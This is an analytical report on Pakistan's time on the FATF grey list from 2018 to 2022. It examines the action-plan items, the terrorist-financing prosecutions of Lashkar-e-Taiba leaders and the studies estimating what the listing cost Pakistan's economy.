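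The opposition controlled the Senate and voted down three more bills, so the government called a joint sitting of both houses in September and passed them there. One tightened the Anti-Money Laundering Act and put estate agents, jewellers, lawyers and accountants under supervisors, which probably accounts for the better grade on non-financial businesses. Another let investigators of terrorist financing use undercover operations and intercept communications with a court's permission. The third brought religious endowments in Islamabad, which pay for many mosques and seminaries, under closer state control.

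Besides new laws, the FATF's tasks required work by the central bank, the corporate regulator, customs, federal investigators and the police of several provinces. Pakistan had to collect statistics and case files from all of them before each deadline, and in 2019 Prime Minister Imran Khan set up a National FATF Coordination Committee to do this. Its head, Hammad Azhar, the minister for economic affairs, also led Pakistan's delegations to the plenaries.

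By October 2020, according to Dawn's *FATF says good, but not good enough*, the laws and systems were largely in place and most of the remaining items concerned prosecution.

### What "largely addressed" means

A country could complete a task for the FATF without addressing it fully. The FATF's *5th Round Procedures* grades each task as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. A task is largely addressed when only minor improvements are still necessary. If it needs moderate improvements, it is partly addressed and remains open. These rules are for the evaluation round after Pakistan's, but Pakistan's reviewers seem to have used a similar scale. Pakistan's government sorted its tasks into "largely addressed", "partially addressed" and "incomplete" in the Press Information Department's *PRESS RELEASE ON FATF PLENARY* (2020).

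That press release says the FATF upgraded nine items in October 2020, although the number of largely addressed items rose by only seven. The other two presumably moved from incomplete to partially addressed, which counts as progress but does not close an item.

In June 2021 the FATF began writing that Pakistan had "completed" 26 items. The standard had apparently not changed, because four months later the FATF's president said Pakistan had "largely addressed" 26, according to South Asia Terrorism Portal's *pakistan to remain on fatf grey list*. A completed item could therefore still have minor faults.

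The table gives the number of items that the FATF judged at least largely addressed, and what it told Pakistan to do next.

| Plenary | 2018 plan (27 items) | 2021 plan (7 items) | Next step for Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5 | – | Finish by February 2020; action if progress is insufficient |
| February 2020 | 14 | – | Finish by June 2020; action if progress is insufficient |
| October 2020 | 21 | – | Finish by February 2021 |
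| February 2021 | 24 | – | Finish before June 2021 |
| June 2021 | 26 | Plan agreed | Finish the last item of the 2018 plan; start the new plan |
| October 2021 | 26 | 4 | Finish the remaining items |
| March 2022 | 26 | 6 | Finish one item in each plan |
| June 2022 | 27 | 7 | Receive an on-site visit |

There is no figure for June 2020 because the FATF had paused its reviews for the pandemic, which gave Pakistan eight months instead of four to prepare for the next one. Pakistan could have deferred its report again in October, as several countries did, but it chose to be reviewed.

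Pakistan progressed fastest between October 2019 and February 2020, when it closed nine items in four months. The explicit threat of further action was also strongest then. In October 2019, the FATF had said this action could include calling on all countries to tell their banks to give "special attention" to dealings with Pakistan. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but Pakistan may also have saved up evidence from earlier months or finished the easier tasks first.

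Pakistan finished the easier tasks, which fell to regulators, before those that fell to the police and the courts. By February 2020 the FATF no longer listed risk assessment and coordination as unfinished. By October it had also removed hawala, cash controls and the facilities of designated groups from the list. The four remaining headings all concerned investigations, sentences and the enforcement of sanctions. In February 2021 three items were left, which the British Virgin Islands Financial Services Commission reproduced in a notice to local firms: prosecuting people who acted for designated persons and groups, passing dissuasive sentences, and applying financial sanctions to those acting on behalf of designated terrorists.

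As Pakistan completed more items, the FATF softened its tone. It repeated its threat in February 2020, with particular emphasis on "prosecuting and penalising" terrorist financing, but dropped it from October 2020. Its president, Marcus Pleyer, said of countries that were making progress, "We give them a chance to repair the outstanding issues" (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). In March 2022 the FATF threatened Cambodia and Panama, which had also overrun their deadlines, with a call for enhanced due diligence, but it only encouraged Pakistan to finish an item that was more than two years overdue. That item was probably the one that mattered most to the countries that had pushed for the listing, although a count of 26 out of 27 made Pakistan look nearly finished.

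### The second plan

Pakistan's poor evaluation in 2019 started a separate process. According to *PAKISTAN REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO IMPLEMENT FATF ACTION PLAN* (Pakistan's Press Information Department, 2019), the October 2019 plenary gave Pakistan the usual twelve months of observation. The pandemic probably lengthened this period. In June 2021 the FATF decided that serious deficiencies remained, and Pakistan committed to a second plan, aimed mainly at money laundering.

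The FATF summarised the plan under six headings, although it counted seven items:

- amend the law on mutual legal assistance to improve international cooperation;
- seek other countries' help in enforcing designations under Resolution 1373;
- supervise non-financial businesses according to their risks and penalise them where necessary;
- penalise companies and trusts that fail to disclose their real owners;
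- increase money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, and keep confiscating the proceeds of crime;
- check that non-financial businesses obey the rules against financing weapons of mass destruction.

The heading on money-laundering cases evidently contained two items, since by March 2022 the FATF was satisfied with Pakistan's confiscations but still wanted a "positive and sustained trend" of complex investigations and prosecutions.

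The plan follows the evaluation closely. It covers the subjects of all four Recommendations on which Pakistan had been non-compliant: customer checks by non-financial businesses, the supervision of those businesses, the ownership of trusts, and the freezing and confiscation of assets at another country's request. It includes some of these even though Pakistan had since improved its laws. The FATF asked for amendments to the Mutual Legal Assistance Act when the Act was less than a year old. Non-financial businesses already had better rules on customer checks, but now faced inspections and penalties as well.

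Pakistan moved much faster this time. The FATF reported that by October 2021 Pakistan had amended its laws on international cooperation, supervised non-financial businesses and penalised failures to disclose ownership. The FATF's president said it had completed four of the seven items. The total rose to six in March 2022 and to seven in June, ahead of the plan's deadlines. It helped that Pakistan had known about these faults since 2019 and now had an experienced committee to manage the work. The task was also less dangerous, because inspecting jewellers does not require a government to confront an armed group.

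Once the second plan was added in June 2021, completing the first was no longer enough to get Pakistan off the list, because it also had to deal with money laundering. Before then, an official in Islamabad could argue that prosecuting a few more militant leaders would get the country removed. The FATF was following its ordinary procedure after a bad evaluation, but the second plan weakened the link between the penalty and the armed groups just when the most sensitive task was the only one left in the original plan. This may not have delayed Pakistan's removal much, since it completed the last item of each plan by the same plenary.

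### The item on senior leaders

The published wording of the first plan's last item changed. In June 2018 the FATF asked for investigations and prosecutions that targeted designated persons and groups and those acting for them, without mentioning rank. In February 2021 the unfinished part concerned people and groups acting for those designated. In June 2021 the FATF said the one remaining item was to show that investigations and prosecutions "target senior leaders and commanders of UN designated terrorist groups".

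This may not have been a new demand, though a Pakistani official could reasonably have seen it as one. The published headings were summaries, and the full plan may have specified leaders from the beginning. A *Times of India* report of February 2020, summarised in South Asia Terrorism Portal's *convict prosecute terrorist leaders faft warns pakistan* (2020), offers some support for this. It says the plan required the "conviction and prosecution of top leaders" of all terrorist organisations, but it drew on Indian diplomats, who had good reason to prefer the strictest reading. The FATF's own statements in 2021 and 2022 refer to investigations and prosecutions, and never mention convictions of leaders as a condition.

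The distinction was useful to Pakistan because a government can order a prosecution more easily than it can guarantee a conviction that survives appeal. It also meant that the FATF could not judge progress from statistics alone. A single case against a commander might reflect a real change of policy or be meant only to impress the next plenary, and the FATF did not publish how many cases it would accept as sufficient, or against whom.

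The FATF revealed very little in its statements from this period. In October 2021 it noted that Pakistan had "reported some steps" and encouraged the country to continue. In March 2022 it repeated the request in almost the same words. In June 2022 it said Pakistan had shown that its investigations and prosecutions targeted senior leaders and commanders. The FATF did not name the cases that had persuaded it, although Pakistan had offered its prosecutions of Hafiz Saeed and other leaders as evidence.

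### The visit and the delisting

At the same plenary, the FATF found that Pakistan had "substantially completed" both plans. It kept the country on the grey list until a team could make the usual on-site visit to check the reforms and the political commitment behind them.

When grading the items, reviewers in Paris could accept a file showing that Pakistan had taken over a clinic from a banned charity. A team in Pakistan could ask officials who was running the clinic now, how they were paying for it and what would happen if the old managers came back. Political commitment was harder to inspect, particularly because the government had changed only two months before the June plenary. Parliament removed Imran Khan in April 2022, leaving the reforms to some of the same parties that had voted down three of his bills in 2020.

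A joint team from the FATF and the APG visited Pakistan from 29 August to 2 September 2022, and the Plenary removed the country from the list on 21 October. FATF (2022) gives the reasons in two sentences and does not describe what the team saw. It says Pakistan had "strengthened the effectiveness" of its system and corrected technical deficiencies, and had thereby met its commitments on all 34 items.

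The standard was somewhat higher than the one Pakistan had met in 2015, because the plan itself had asked for results. But the reference to effectiveness alone is weak evidence about Pakistan, because it had become the normal way to announce a removal. The FATF had used it for Iceland and Mongolia in 2020 and for Malta in June 2022.

The FATF removed Pakistan and Nicaragua from the grey list at the same meeting. It said it was "strongly concerned" that Nicaragua might be misusing the FATF's standards to suppress charities and other non-profit groups, but attached no such warning to Pakistan's removal. It asked only that Pakistan continue to work with the APG to improve its system.

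## What did Pakistan do against Lashkar-e-Taiba's leaders and organisations?

In 2019 Pakistan banned LeT's charities and took over many of their buildings. Between 2020 and 2022 its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi and Sajid Mir, three men whom India and the United States accuse of organising the Mumbai attack. The convictions were for terrorist financing, not the killings. Pakistan had detained Saeed and Lakhvi before but had never managed to keep them in custody.

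### Arrest and release

After the Mumbai attack, the government put Saeed and his aides under house arrest (Yousaf, 2022, *The game of credits*), which let it hold him without proving a crime. Police also charged him over speeches in Faisalabad in which he allegedly asked for donations to JuD. Two judges of the Lahore High Court dismissed the charges in October 2009 for lack of evidence, according to JURIST's *Pakistan court drops charges against leader of group suspected in Mumbai terror* (2009). One charge was seeking money for a banned group, and Pakistan had not yet clearly banned JuD.

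Police also detained Lakhvi within days of the attack. He got out in 2015, according to RFE/RL, and the Mumbai case against him remained unfinished.

In January 2017 the government put Saeed under house arrest again, shortly before an FATF meeting, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. A court ordered his release on 22 November 2017, according to The Peninsula's *Pakistani court jails Hafiz Saeed for an extra 31 years* (2022). The FATF had discussed Pakistan in Buenos Aires earlier that month. The Pakistani journalist Zahid Hussain writes in Arab News' *Hafiz Saeed and FATF grey list* that the courts had freed Saeed every time the government detained him.

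Saeed's network took part in the July 2018 general election, a month after the grey-listing. Election officials had refused an electoral symbol to the Milli Muslim League, a party of his followers, so his affiliates stood for another party and put his face on its banners. According to the Observer Research Foundation, visiting teams from the FATF and the APG asked about this twice and did not get a convincing answer.

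### The ban and the takeovers

After the February 2018 decree lapsed, the government announced a new ban on JuD and FIF on 21 February 2019, and the interior ministry formally notified it on 5 March.

Pakistani law makes it easy to ban an organisation. Under section 11-B of the Anti-Terrorism Act, the government needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that an organisation is involved in terrorism, or that a banned person or group controls it or directs its actions. The Lahore High Court set out this test in *Malik Zafar Iqbal etc. versus State etc* (2021), a later JuD case. The government used this power to ban the trusts that held much of JuD's property. Press reports date those bans to April 2019, but the order that the High Court examined, against the Al-Anfaal Trust, is dated 10 May.

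The ban also gave officials grounds to seize property. In early March 2019 the interior ministry said that provincial governments had taken over the management of 182 seminaries, as well as 34 schools or colleges, 163 dispensaries, five hospitals and 184 ambulances. These totals covered several banned groups, so JuD and FIF's share is uncertain, although they ran the largest charitable network of this kind.

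The provinces therefore became responsible for hiring teachers, paying drivers and stocking clinics, which was much more intrusive than freezing a bank account. But a province could take over a facility on paper while the same staff stayed in the same building and locals still called it JuD's. *Pakistan's FATF Woes* (Chowdhury 2020) reports that UN and FATF representatives visited JuD's headquarters at Muridke, near Lahore, in March 2020 and found the government's actions "satisfactory". It gives no source for that verdict, and the FATF's published statements do not mention it.

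### Hafiz Saeed

Police shifted their focus from the organisations to their leaders on 3 July 2019, twelve days after the FATF warned Pakistan to finish its plan by October. The Punjab police's Counter-Terrorism Department opened 23 cases against Saeed and 12 aides, accusing them of using five trusts, including Al-Anfaal, to raise money for terrorism and accumulate property.

On 17 July police arrested Saeed as he travelled between Gujranwala and Lahore. The FATF may not have been the only reason for the timing. Imran Khan was about to visit Washington, and Arab News notes that President Trump welcomed the arrest and suggested that it resulted from two years of American pressure.

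A Lahore anti-terrorism court charged Saeed in December with collecting money in several cities through assets he held "ostensibly for charitable purposes" (JURIST, *Pakistan anti-terrorism court convicts Hafiz Saeed in two terror-financing cases*, 2020). According to The News' *Hafiz Saeed jailed for 11 years*, the hearings focused on the Markaz al-Qadsia, a JuD centre in Lahore that prosecutors said the group ran on the money it raised. The defence answered that Saeed and his colleagues had left LeT before Pakistan banned it in 2002, and that the trust in the case had existed to build mosques.

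The judge convicted Saeed on 12 February 2020, nine days before the FATF's decision. In each of two cases, Saeed received five years for raising and using illegal funds and about six months for belonging to a banned organisation. The sentences in the two cases ran concurrently, so he faced about five and a half years, not the 11 that some headlines reported. The court also counted the time since his arrest, so on this sentence alone he would have been due for release in early 2025. Malik Zafar Iqbal, the secretary of the Al-Anfaal Trust, received similar terms.

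Alice Wells, the senior American diplomat for South Asia, called the conviction "an important step forward", according to *Anti-Terror Agency Keeps Pakistan on 'Gray List'* (Gul, 2020). But that month the FATF still singled out the prosecution and punishment of terrorist financing as Pakistan's main failing.

Saeed's lawyer said he would appeal. The law gives the High Court seven working days to decide such appeals, but a Lahore advocate told The News that its backlog made this highly unlikely. On 19 November 2020, while Saeed was still serving the February sentences, the same court system convicted him in two more cases. He would serve no extra time because the new terms also ran concurrently, according to Dawn's *Hafiz Saeed convicted in another terror financing case*. Newsweek Pakistan reported that the court also ordered the confiscation of properties. In December a court gave him another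 fifteen and a half years.

The sentence of 8 April 2022 is the one that news reports most often quote, with totals of 31, 32 or 33 years. Police had accused Saeed of raising money to build a mosque and a seminary, and the judge called the evidence "tangible and convincing". The totals differ because each consists of several shorter terms:

- **33 years:** Dawn (2022) lists three five-year terms in each of two cases, plus 18 months in each for an offence connected with belonging to or supporting a banned group. That makes sixteen and a half years per case.
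- **32 years:** Wahab (2022), in *Anti-terrorism court sentences Hafiz Saeed to 32 years in jail*, gives this total. It fits if the shorter term was 18 months in one case and six months in the other.
- **31 years:** Reuters took this figure from court documents. It fits if the shorter term was six months in both cases. The Express Tribune's *JuD chief gets more jail time* (2022) also gives 31, but its own components, of sixteen and a half and fifteen and a half years, add up to 32.

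The legal limits on sentences fit the figure of 32 slightly better. Dawn reports two 18-month terms. It puts one under section 11-F(2), the membership offence, which carries a maximum of six months according to Newsweek Pakistan. The other falls under a subsection on soliciting support for a banned group, which allows longer sentences.

All three totals exaggerate the time Saeed would spend in prison because, according to Dawn, the sentences all ran concurrently and the longest was five years. Reuters could not immediately establish how long he would serve. The court also ordered his property confiscated, including the mosque and seminary buildings. The confiscation may have mattered more to the organisation than whether the sentences totalled 31 or 33 years.

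### Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi

Lakhvi's case took days, compared with months for Saeed's. Police announced on 2 January 2021 that they had arrested him in Lahore, and a court sentenced him on 8 January, about seven weeks before the next FATF decision. The Anti-Terrorism Act requires its special courts to hear cases daily and decide them within seven days, so the speed was lawful, though evidently unusual.

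Lakhvi was charged with running a medical dispensary in Kot Lakhpat, a district of Lahore, to collect and distribute money for terrorism. Dawn's *Lahore ATC sentences LeT's Lakhvi to 5 years imprisonment for terror financing* (2021) reports that the court convicted him on three counts, ordered the arrest of a co-accused, Abu Anas Mohsin, and handed the dispensary to the state. It does not describe the accounts, witnesses or payments that connected the dispensary to LeT's operations. Reports of the verdict do not mention an appeal.

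The court sentenced Lakhvi to five years on each of three counts, to run concurrently, for a total of five years. Some reports, including Zulqernain (2021), incorrectly say that he received 15 years.

The FATF could reasonably see the case against Lakhvi as progress, because the UN sanctions committee describes him as LeT's chief of operations, whereas most of the other defendants had run charities and trusts. But he had been on bail for more than five years, so finding him had not been the obstacle.

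### Sajid Mir

Pakistan said Mir was harder to find. American investigators allege that he was the chief planner of the Mumbai attack and helped direct the gunmen from Pakistan while it was under way. A court in Illinois indicted him in 2011, and the United States offered $5 million for information about him.

According to Dawn, Pakistani officials had claimed that Mir was dead, and Western governments asked for proof. By late 2021 the question had become a "major sticking point" in the FATF's assessment. This fits comments Dawn reported that October from Hammad Azhar, the minister in charge of the FATF work, when only the item on senior leaders remained in the first plan. He said most countries thought Pakistan had finished the plan and only "some countries" disagreed.

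A court then convicted Mir, but the conviction became public only in late June 2022, after the FATF had found both action plans substantially complete. According to court documents seen by the Associated Press and summarised in Al Jazeera's *Pakistan jails man linked to Mumbai attacks for terror financing*, police arrested Mir in 2020 and a court in Gujranwala sentenced him to 15 years on 16 May 2022. Dawn instead reported that he was arrested in late April 2022 and sentenced in Lahore in early June to fifteen and a half years and a fine of 420,000 rupees. The court documents are the better evidence for the date of the sentence. A foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the conviction on the record in Arab News' *Pakistan confirms jail term for alleged mastermind of 2008 Mumbai attacks* (2022).

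Pakistan's authorities appear to have had more control over Mir's case than they had admitted, whether police arrested him in 2020 or in April 2022. If the arrest was in 2020, Pakistan held him for a year or more while other governments were still trying to establish whether he was alive. If it was in April 2022, the state found a man it had declared dead, tried him and convicted him within about two months of the FATF's decision.

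Very little is known about the evidence against Mir. The documents identified him as a member of a charity that Saeed had founded, but gave no details of how he had financed terrorism. A counter-terrorism official told the Associated Press that Mir planned to appeal. Mir was one of the most wanted men in the world, but his trial was secret and journalists could not watch it. Dawn reports that Pakistani officials showcased the conviction to the FATF and that it helped to persuade the members. Yousaf instead credits Saeed's April sentence with helping to persuade them.

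### Other leaders, and four ambulances

By April 2022 the Counter-Terrorism Department had registered 41 cases against JuD leaders, including Saeed and his aides. Trial courts had decided 27 of them according to Dawn, or 31 according to Wahab, though such decisions can be overturned on appeal. Saeed had been convicted in seven of the decided cases. Chowdhury notes that Pakistan claimed 700 terrorist-financing investigations nationwide by early 2020, but an investigation can end without a charge.

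Malik Zafar Iqbal and JuD's spokesman, Yahya Mujahid, were sentenced several times in these cases, including to fifteen and a half years each in one of them. Abdul Rehman Makki, Saeed's brother-in-law and deputy, received much shorter sentences. Sheikh's *Four JuD leaders convicted in terror finance case* describes a case in which he received one year, and he received six months in at least two others.

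Indian Defence Review, a partisan source, argues that Pakistan gave lower-level members longer sentences than their superiors. Makki's record supports this, although in one of these cases prosecutors had charged him only with membership, which carries a short term. Mir's 15-year sentence is evidence against the claim.

One of Makki's cases shows how weak a prosecution could be. In November 2020 a police inspector in Lahore recorded a tip that the Al-Anfaal Trust had bought four ambulances as part of a scheme to raise money for LeT. Investigators questioned three leaders who were already in prison on 27 March 2021, and police arrested three alleged fundraisers two days later. The court charged all six men on 1 April and convicted them on 3 April. Five received nine-year terms for providing or receiving the money, and Makki received six months for membership.

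The Lahore High Court acquitted all six on 12 October 2021. They were charged with raising money for the ambulances at about eleven in the morning on 10 November 2020, the date of the tip. Iqbal and Mujahid (named in the judgment as Muhammad Yahya Aziz) were in prison that morning. The trust had bought the ambulances in 2010 and 2011, at least eight years before the government banned it. The judges held that helping an organisation was an offence under these sections only if the government had already banned it.

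The prosecution could still have won by proving that the money went to LeT itself, which Pakistan had banned in 2002. To prove this, it relied on one witness, a motorcycle and property dealer who said he had seen the fundraisers hand over money. Prosecutors added him to their witness list only on the day he testified. He could not give the date, place or amount of the payment. The judges concluded that he had probably assumed the money was for terrorism because the government had banned the trust.

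A prosecutor eventually conceded that the charge was defective and asked for a retrial. The judges refused, saying the "prosecution has no case at all". They also pointed out that a ban requires only "reasonable grounds", well short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction.

Dawn's *Six JuD leaders acquitted in terror financing case* (2021) reported the acquittals in November, after the FATF's October plenary. The acquittals did not free Iqbal and Mujahid, who had other convictions. But the High Court's reasoning could apply well beyond the ambulances. Police had opened most of the major cases less than two months after the trusts were banned, so much of the fundraising in those cases must have happened while the trusts were legal. Where prosecutors could not prove a link to LeT or another group that was already banned, the convictions could be overturned on the same grounds.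 The acquittals are also some evidence that the higher courts were not simply following instructions to produce results for the FATF.

### The measures and the FATF's calendar

Pakistan's critics have often pointed out that these measures came close to FATF meetings. Richchariya notes in *The FATF 'Grey List' And Pakistan's Prospects*, for instance, that Lakhvi's sentence came weeks before a plenary. The table gives the time between each step and the nearest date on which the FATF announced its decisions.

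| Date | Measure | Nearest FATF decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | House arrest of Saeed | About a month later |
| 9 February 2018 | Decree making a UN listing grounds for a ban | Two weeks later |
| 21 February 2019 | Announcement of the ban on JuD and FIF | One day later |
| 10 May 2019 | Ban on the Al-Anfaal Trust | Six weeks later |
| 3 July 2019 | Cases against 13 JuD leaders | Twelve days earlier |
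| 17 July 2019 | Arrest of Saeed | Nearly four weeks earlier |
| 12 February 2020 | First sentence for Saeed | Nine days later |
| 19 November 2020 | Further sentences for Saeed | Four weeks earlier |
| 8 January 2021 | Sentence for Lakhvi | Seven weeks later |
| 3 April 2021 | Conviction of six men over the ambulances | Five weeks earlier |
| 12 October 2021 | Acquittal of the six on appeal | Nine days later |
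| 8 April 2022 | Further sentences for Saeed | Five weeks earlier |
| 16 May 2022 | Sentence for Mir | A month later |

Timing alone is weaker evidence of FATF influence than it looks, because the FATF normally meets every four months and almost anything Pakistan did would have fallen within about two months of a decision. Three of the twelve measures against the network came in the two weeks before a decision, where one or two would be expected by chance. Other events also mattered. The ban of February 2019 came a week after a JeM suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, when Pakistan was under pressure from several directions.

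The decree, the ban and Saeed's first conviction still look hurried, because each addressed a well-known complaint just before the FATF was due to discuss it. In Mir's case, Dawn's account of what delegates wanted is better evidence than the timing.

### Why terrorist financing and not Mumbai?

The FATF had asked Pakistan to prosecute terrorist financing, so Pakistan could complete the item on senior leaders without a trial over the Mumbai attack.

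Membership and financing charges were much easier to prove than involvement in an attack. Prosecutors needed to show that a man belonged to a banned organisation, or had raised or handled money for one, but did not have to link a particular donation to an attack. Most of the evidence was in Pakistan, in trust deeds, lists of trustees, vehicle registrations and land records. To convict Lakhvi of the Mumbai killings, prosecutors would have had to connect him to ten gunmen in another country, and India or the United States held much of the evidence. India had long demanded that Pakistan try him, but according to Dawn, Pakistan said India had not supplied concrete evidence.

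There may also have been a less public reason for bringing financing cases. A trial about a dispensary was unlikely to raise the questions that a full trial over Mumbai could have raised about what Pakistan's security services knew of LeT's plans. The financing cases also let the courts take property from the network, which a murder conviction might not have done.

But the penalties were light for men accused of organising the Mumbai attack, which killed 166 people. Lakhvi's five-year sentence would have ended in early 2026. The convictions also did not settle who was responsible for the attack. When Mir was convicted, Pakistan had never charged Saeed over Mumbai, and Mir's own sentence was unrelated to it. Lakhvi did face a Mumbai case, but he had been out on bail since 2015 by the time police arrested him over the dispensary.

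## What did the listing cost Pakistan, and was it this pressure that moved it?

The usual figure for what grey-listing cost Pakistan is $38 billion, from a February 2021 paper by Tabadlab, an Islamabad think tank. The paper covers 2008 to 2019, so most of that sum is from before the 2018 listing. The only full year of that listing it covers is 2019, for which it estimates a loss of $10.3 billion.

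### The $38 billion estimate

Naafey Sardar, the economist who wrote the paper, used a method called synthetic control. It combines other countries into a weighted mix whose economy moved like Pakistan's before 2008, then uses that mix to estimate how Pakistan would have done without the listings. The later gap between this estimate and Pakistan's actual economy is counted as the cost of the listings. Asia Times reports that Sardar took the method from a 2003 study of what conflict had cost Spain's Basque Country.

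He attributes $4.5 billion of the loss to exports and $3.6 billion to foreign direct investment. The largest part, presumably 58 per cent of the total, is lower spending by households and the government. Asia Times describes the 58 per cent as a drop in consumption, but a drop that large would have been obvious in Pakistan.

The method attributes to the FATF anything that hurt Pakistan but spared the comparison countries. *FATF grey-listing caused ‘$38b losses’* (Rana, 2021) gives enough of the yearly figures to show how much this weakness matters.

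| Period | Estimated effect on GDP | Pakistan's position with the FATF | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $6 billion loss | Under monitoring | Floods across about a fifth of the country |
| 2012–2015 | $13.4 billion loss | Under monitoring until February 2015 | Severe power shortages |
| 2016 | $1.5 billion loss | Not listed | Falling exports |
| 2017–2018 | Gains | Not listed until June 2018 | Chinese-financed construction boom |
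| 2019 | $10.3 billion loss | On the grey list | Currency crisis and IMF programme |

The FATF's own documents show that it was still monitoring Pakistan in 2010, which Rana counts as a year off the list. The timing therefore doesn't rule out the FATF as a cause of that year's loss, the second-largest annual loss, but the 2010 floods are a better reason to doubt that it was. In 2019 Pakistan was short of foreign currency, the rupee had fallen sharply, and the central bank raised interest rates above 13 per cent. All of this would have cut consumption, which accounts for $6.5 billion of that year's estimated loss, even without any FATF action.

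The paper concedes that events just before or after a listing can distort its results, but Sardar told Asia Times that the findings were "indisputable". He also pointed out that the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, had claimed in 2019 that grey-listing could cost $10 billion a year. Qureshi's figure agrees with the paper's estimate, but it is a weak check because he was a politician arguing that the listing was unjust.

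Later writers have often misdated the $38 billion total. South Asian Voices' *Pakistan Seeks to Move off FATF's Gray List* says Pakistan lost it "since 2018", which puts the cost of the last listing at almost four times the original paper's estimate.

### What other countries lost

The best-known cross-country estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper. It found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joins the grey list. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other lending each fall by about 3 per cent of GDP or slightly more.

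Kida and Paetzold started with 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Missing data cut this to 81, of which the FATF had listed 28. Their main difficulty was that listed countries tend to have other problems that also drive money away. To account for these, they assembled 2,842 possible control variables, such as American interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings in various combinations. They selected among them using lasso, an algorithm that penalises complexity and so discards variables that add little. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts a listing. Then they estimated the effect of listing with both sets of variables held constant, from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after.

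The result is negative with every window used, but its size varies from 4.8 per cent of GDP with the narrowest to 8.2 per cent with the widest. Listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. In a separate analysis of the quarters around each listing, inflows dropped sharply and then recovered. The paper suggests that investors may have overreacted at first.

There are several reasons not to apply this average to Pakistan. The data end before the 2018 listing. They cover only an earlier Pakistani listing, from February 2008 to February 2015, and the window around its start includes the worst months of the global financial crisis and Pakistan's emergency IMF loan. Pakistan's quarterly GDP had to be estimated from industrial production, and the country is missing from some versions of the analysis. The range of roughly 4.6 to 10.6 per cent of GDP is a confidence interval for the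 average loss, although the paper describes it as the range within which most countries' losses fall. Individual countries can lie well outside it. Pakistan almost certainly does on foreign direct investment, which was already worth less than 1 per cent of its GDP and could hardly have fallen by 3 per cent of GDP.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a more recent working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect. It used data on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed, and combined similar machine-learning methods with a test for a sudden break at the date of listing. Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of Kida and Paetzold's figure. The estimated total, including the rise in outflows, was around 1 per cent of annual GDP, or about $3 billion for an economy of Pakistan's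 size.

Lagarda and Verastegui found larger losses in developing countries than in rich ones, and somewhat smaller losses in countries that trade less or restrict capital more. Pakistan is a developing country that trades little for its size, so the first finding suggests a larger loss and the second a somewhat smaller one. After delisting, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows came back.

Other researchers have found little or no effect from listing. Kida and Paetzold, reviewing the literature, report that Kudrle found no systematic effect on 38 tax havens and that Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on bank flows across 126 countries. Morse reported that listing cut bank inflows by 15 to 16 per cent, but her sample had only ten listed countries, and the effect disappeared when Case-Ruchala and Nance ran her model on a wider group. Collin, Cook and Soramaki counted payment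 messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the number they sent. The drop in incoming payments is probably the most relevant finding for Pakistan, whose exporters and families depend on them.

None of these studies measures lost output, so their figures can't directly replace the $38 billion. But if inflows fell by about $3 billion, it is hard to see how the listing alone could have reduced output by $10 billion in 2019.

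### Banks, borrowing and remittances

Warnings about Pakistan's banks are easier to find than records of their losses. In February 2020 the rating agency Moody's called the extended listing "credit negative" for the banks, partly because compliance was becoming more expensive, according to Deccan Herald's *Pakistan's inclusion on grey list is credit negative for banks*. The Express Tribune's *Pakistani banks face threat of losing global business* reports that Moody's also said the banks "still risk losing access to foreign-currency clearing services" through their correspondent banks. The listing was then twenty months old, so the banks had evidently kept at least much of that access.

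Foreign banks also had reasons for caution that did not depend on the FATF. Aaj English TV notes that American regulators fined HBL, one of Pakistan's largest banks, $225 million for compliance failures in 2017, the year before the listing, and fined National Bank of Pakistan $55 million in 2022. The European Union added to the pressure in 2018 by putting Pakistan on its own list of high-risk countries, which obliged European banks to make enhanced checks that the FATF had not requested. Britain did the same in 2021.

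Pakistan continued to borrow while it was listed, but investors demanded a larger premium. It sold ten-year dollar bonds at 6.875 per cent in late 2017, before the listing, and at 7.375 per cent in March 2021, even though American government bonds yielded less by then. The listing was only one of many things that had gone wrong in between. Fitch cut Pakistan's credit rating on the day in October 2022 that the FATF took the country off the list, according to a report the Basel Institute on Governance cites. The economist Yousuf Nazar told Aaj English TV that delisting would reduce scrutiny of international transactions but would not affect the economy as a whole.

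Companies were leaving Pakistan for other reasons too. Dawn's *Foreign banks' exit* attributes the departure of drug makers, airlines and oil companies to repeated balance-of-payments crises and inconsistent policy, and suggests that some might have stayed if the multinational banks had.

Remittances rose during the listing, from about $20 billion in the year to June 2018 to about $31 billion in the year to June 2022, so a large loss of remittances is unlikely. The rise does not show that sending money home was as easy as before. The pandemic stopped travellers from carrying cash, and Pakistan's campaign against hawala dealers, which the FATF had demanded, probably pushed some transfers into banks, where statisticians could count them.

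### Customers and charities

The government had to tighten its financial rules to satisfy the action plan, and none of these estimates includes the burden this put on ordinary Pakistanis. The State Bank of Pakistan's *FATF and AML/CFT Regime in Pakistan* (2018) lists the first round of changes. The central bank changed the rules on customer checks, transfers and the documents needed to open an account. Exchange companies had to collect more paperwork from customers. The post office, which holds savings and transfers money for people without banks, introduced anti-money-laundering regulations. An opinion article in Daily Times says it became harder for citizens to open foreign-currency accounts and for Pakistanis abroad to send money home.

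The central bank penalised institutions that broke the rules, and those institutions reprimanded employees or withheld their pay rises. This gave clerks good reason to turn away customers with incomplete papers. A salaried engineer can produce a payslip and a tax number, but a seamstress who works at home for cash may have neither. If a clerk refuses her an account, she will go on using cash, which is the opposite of what the FATF wants.

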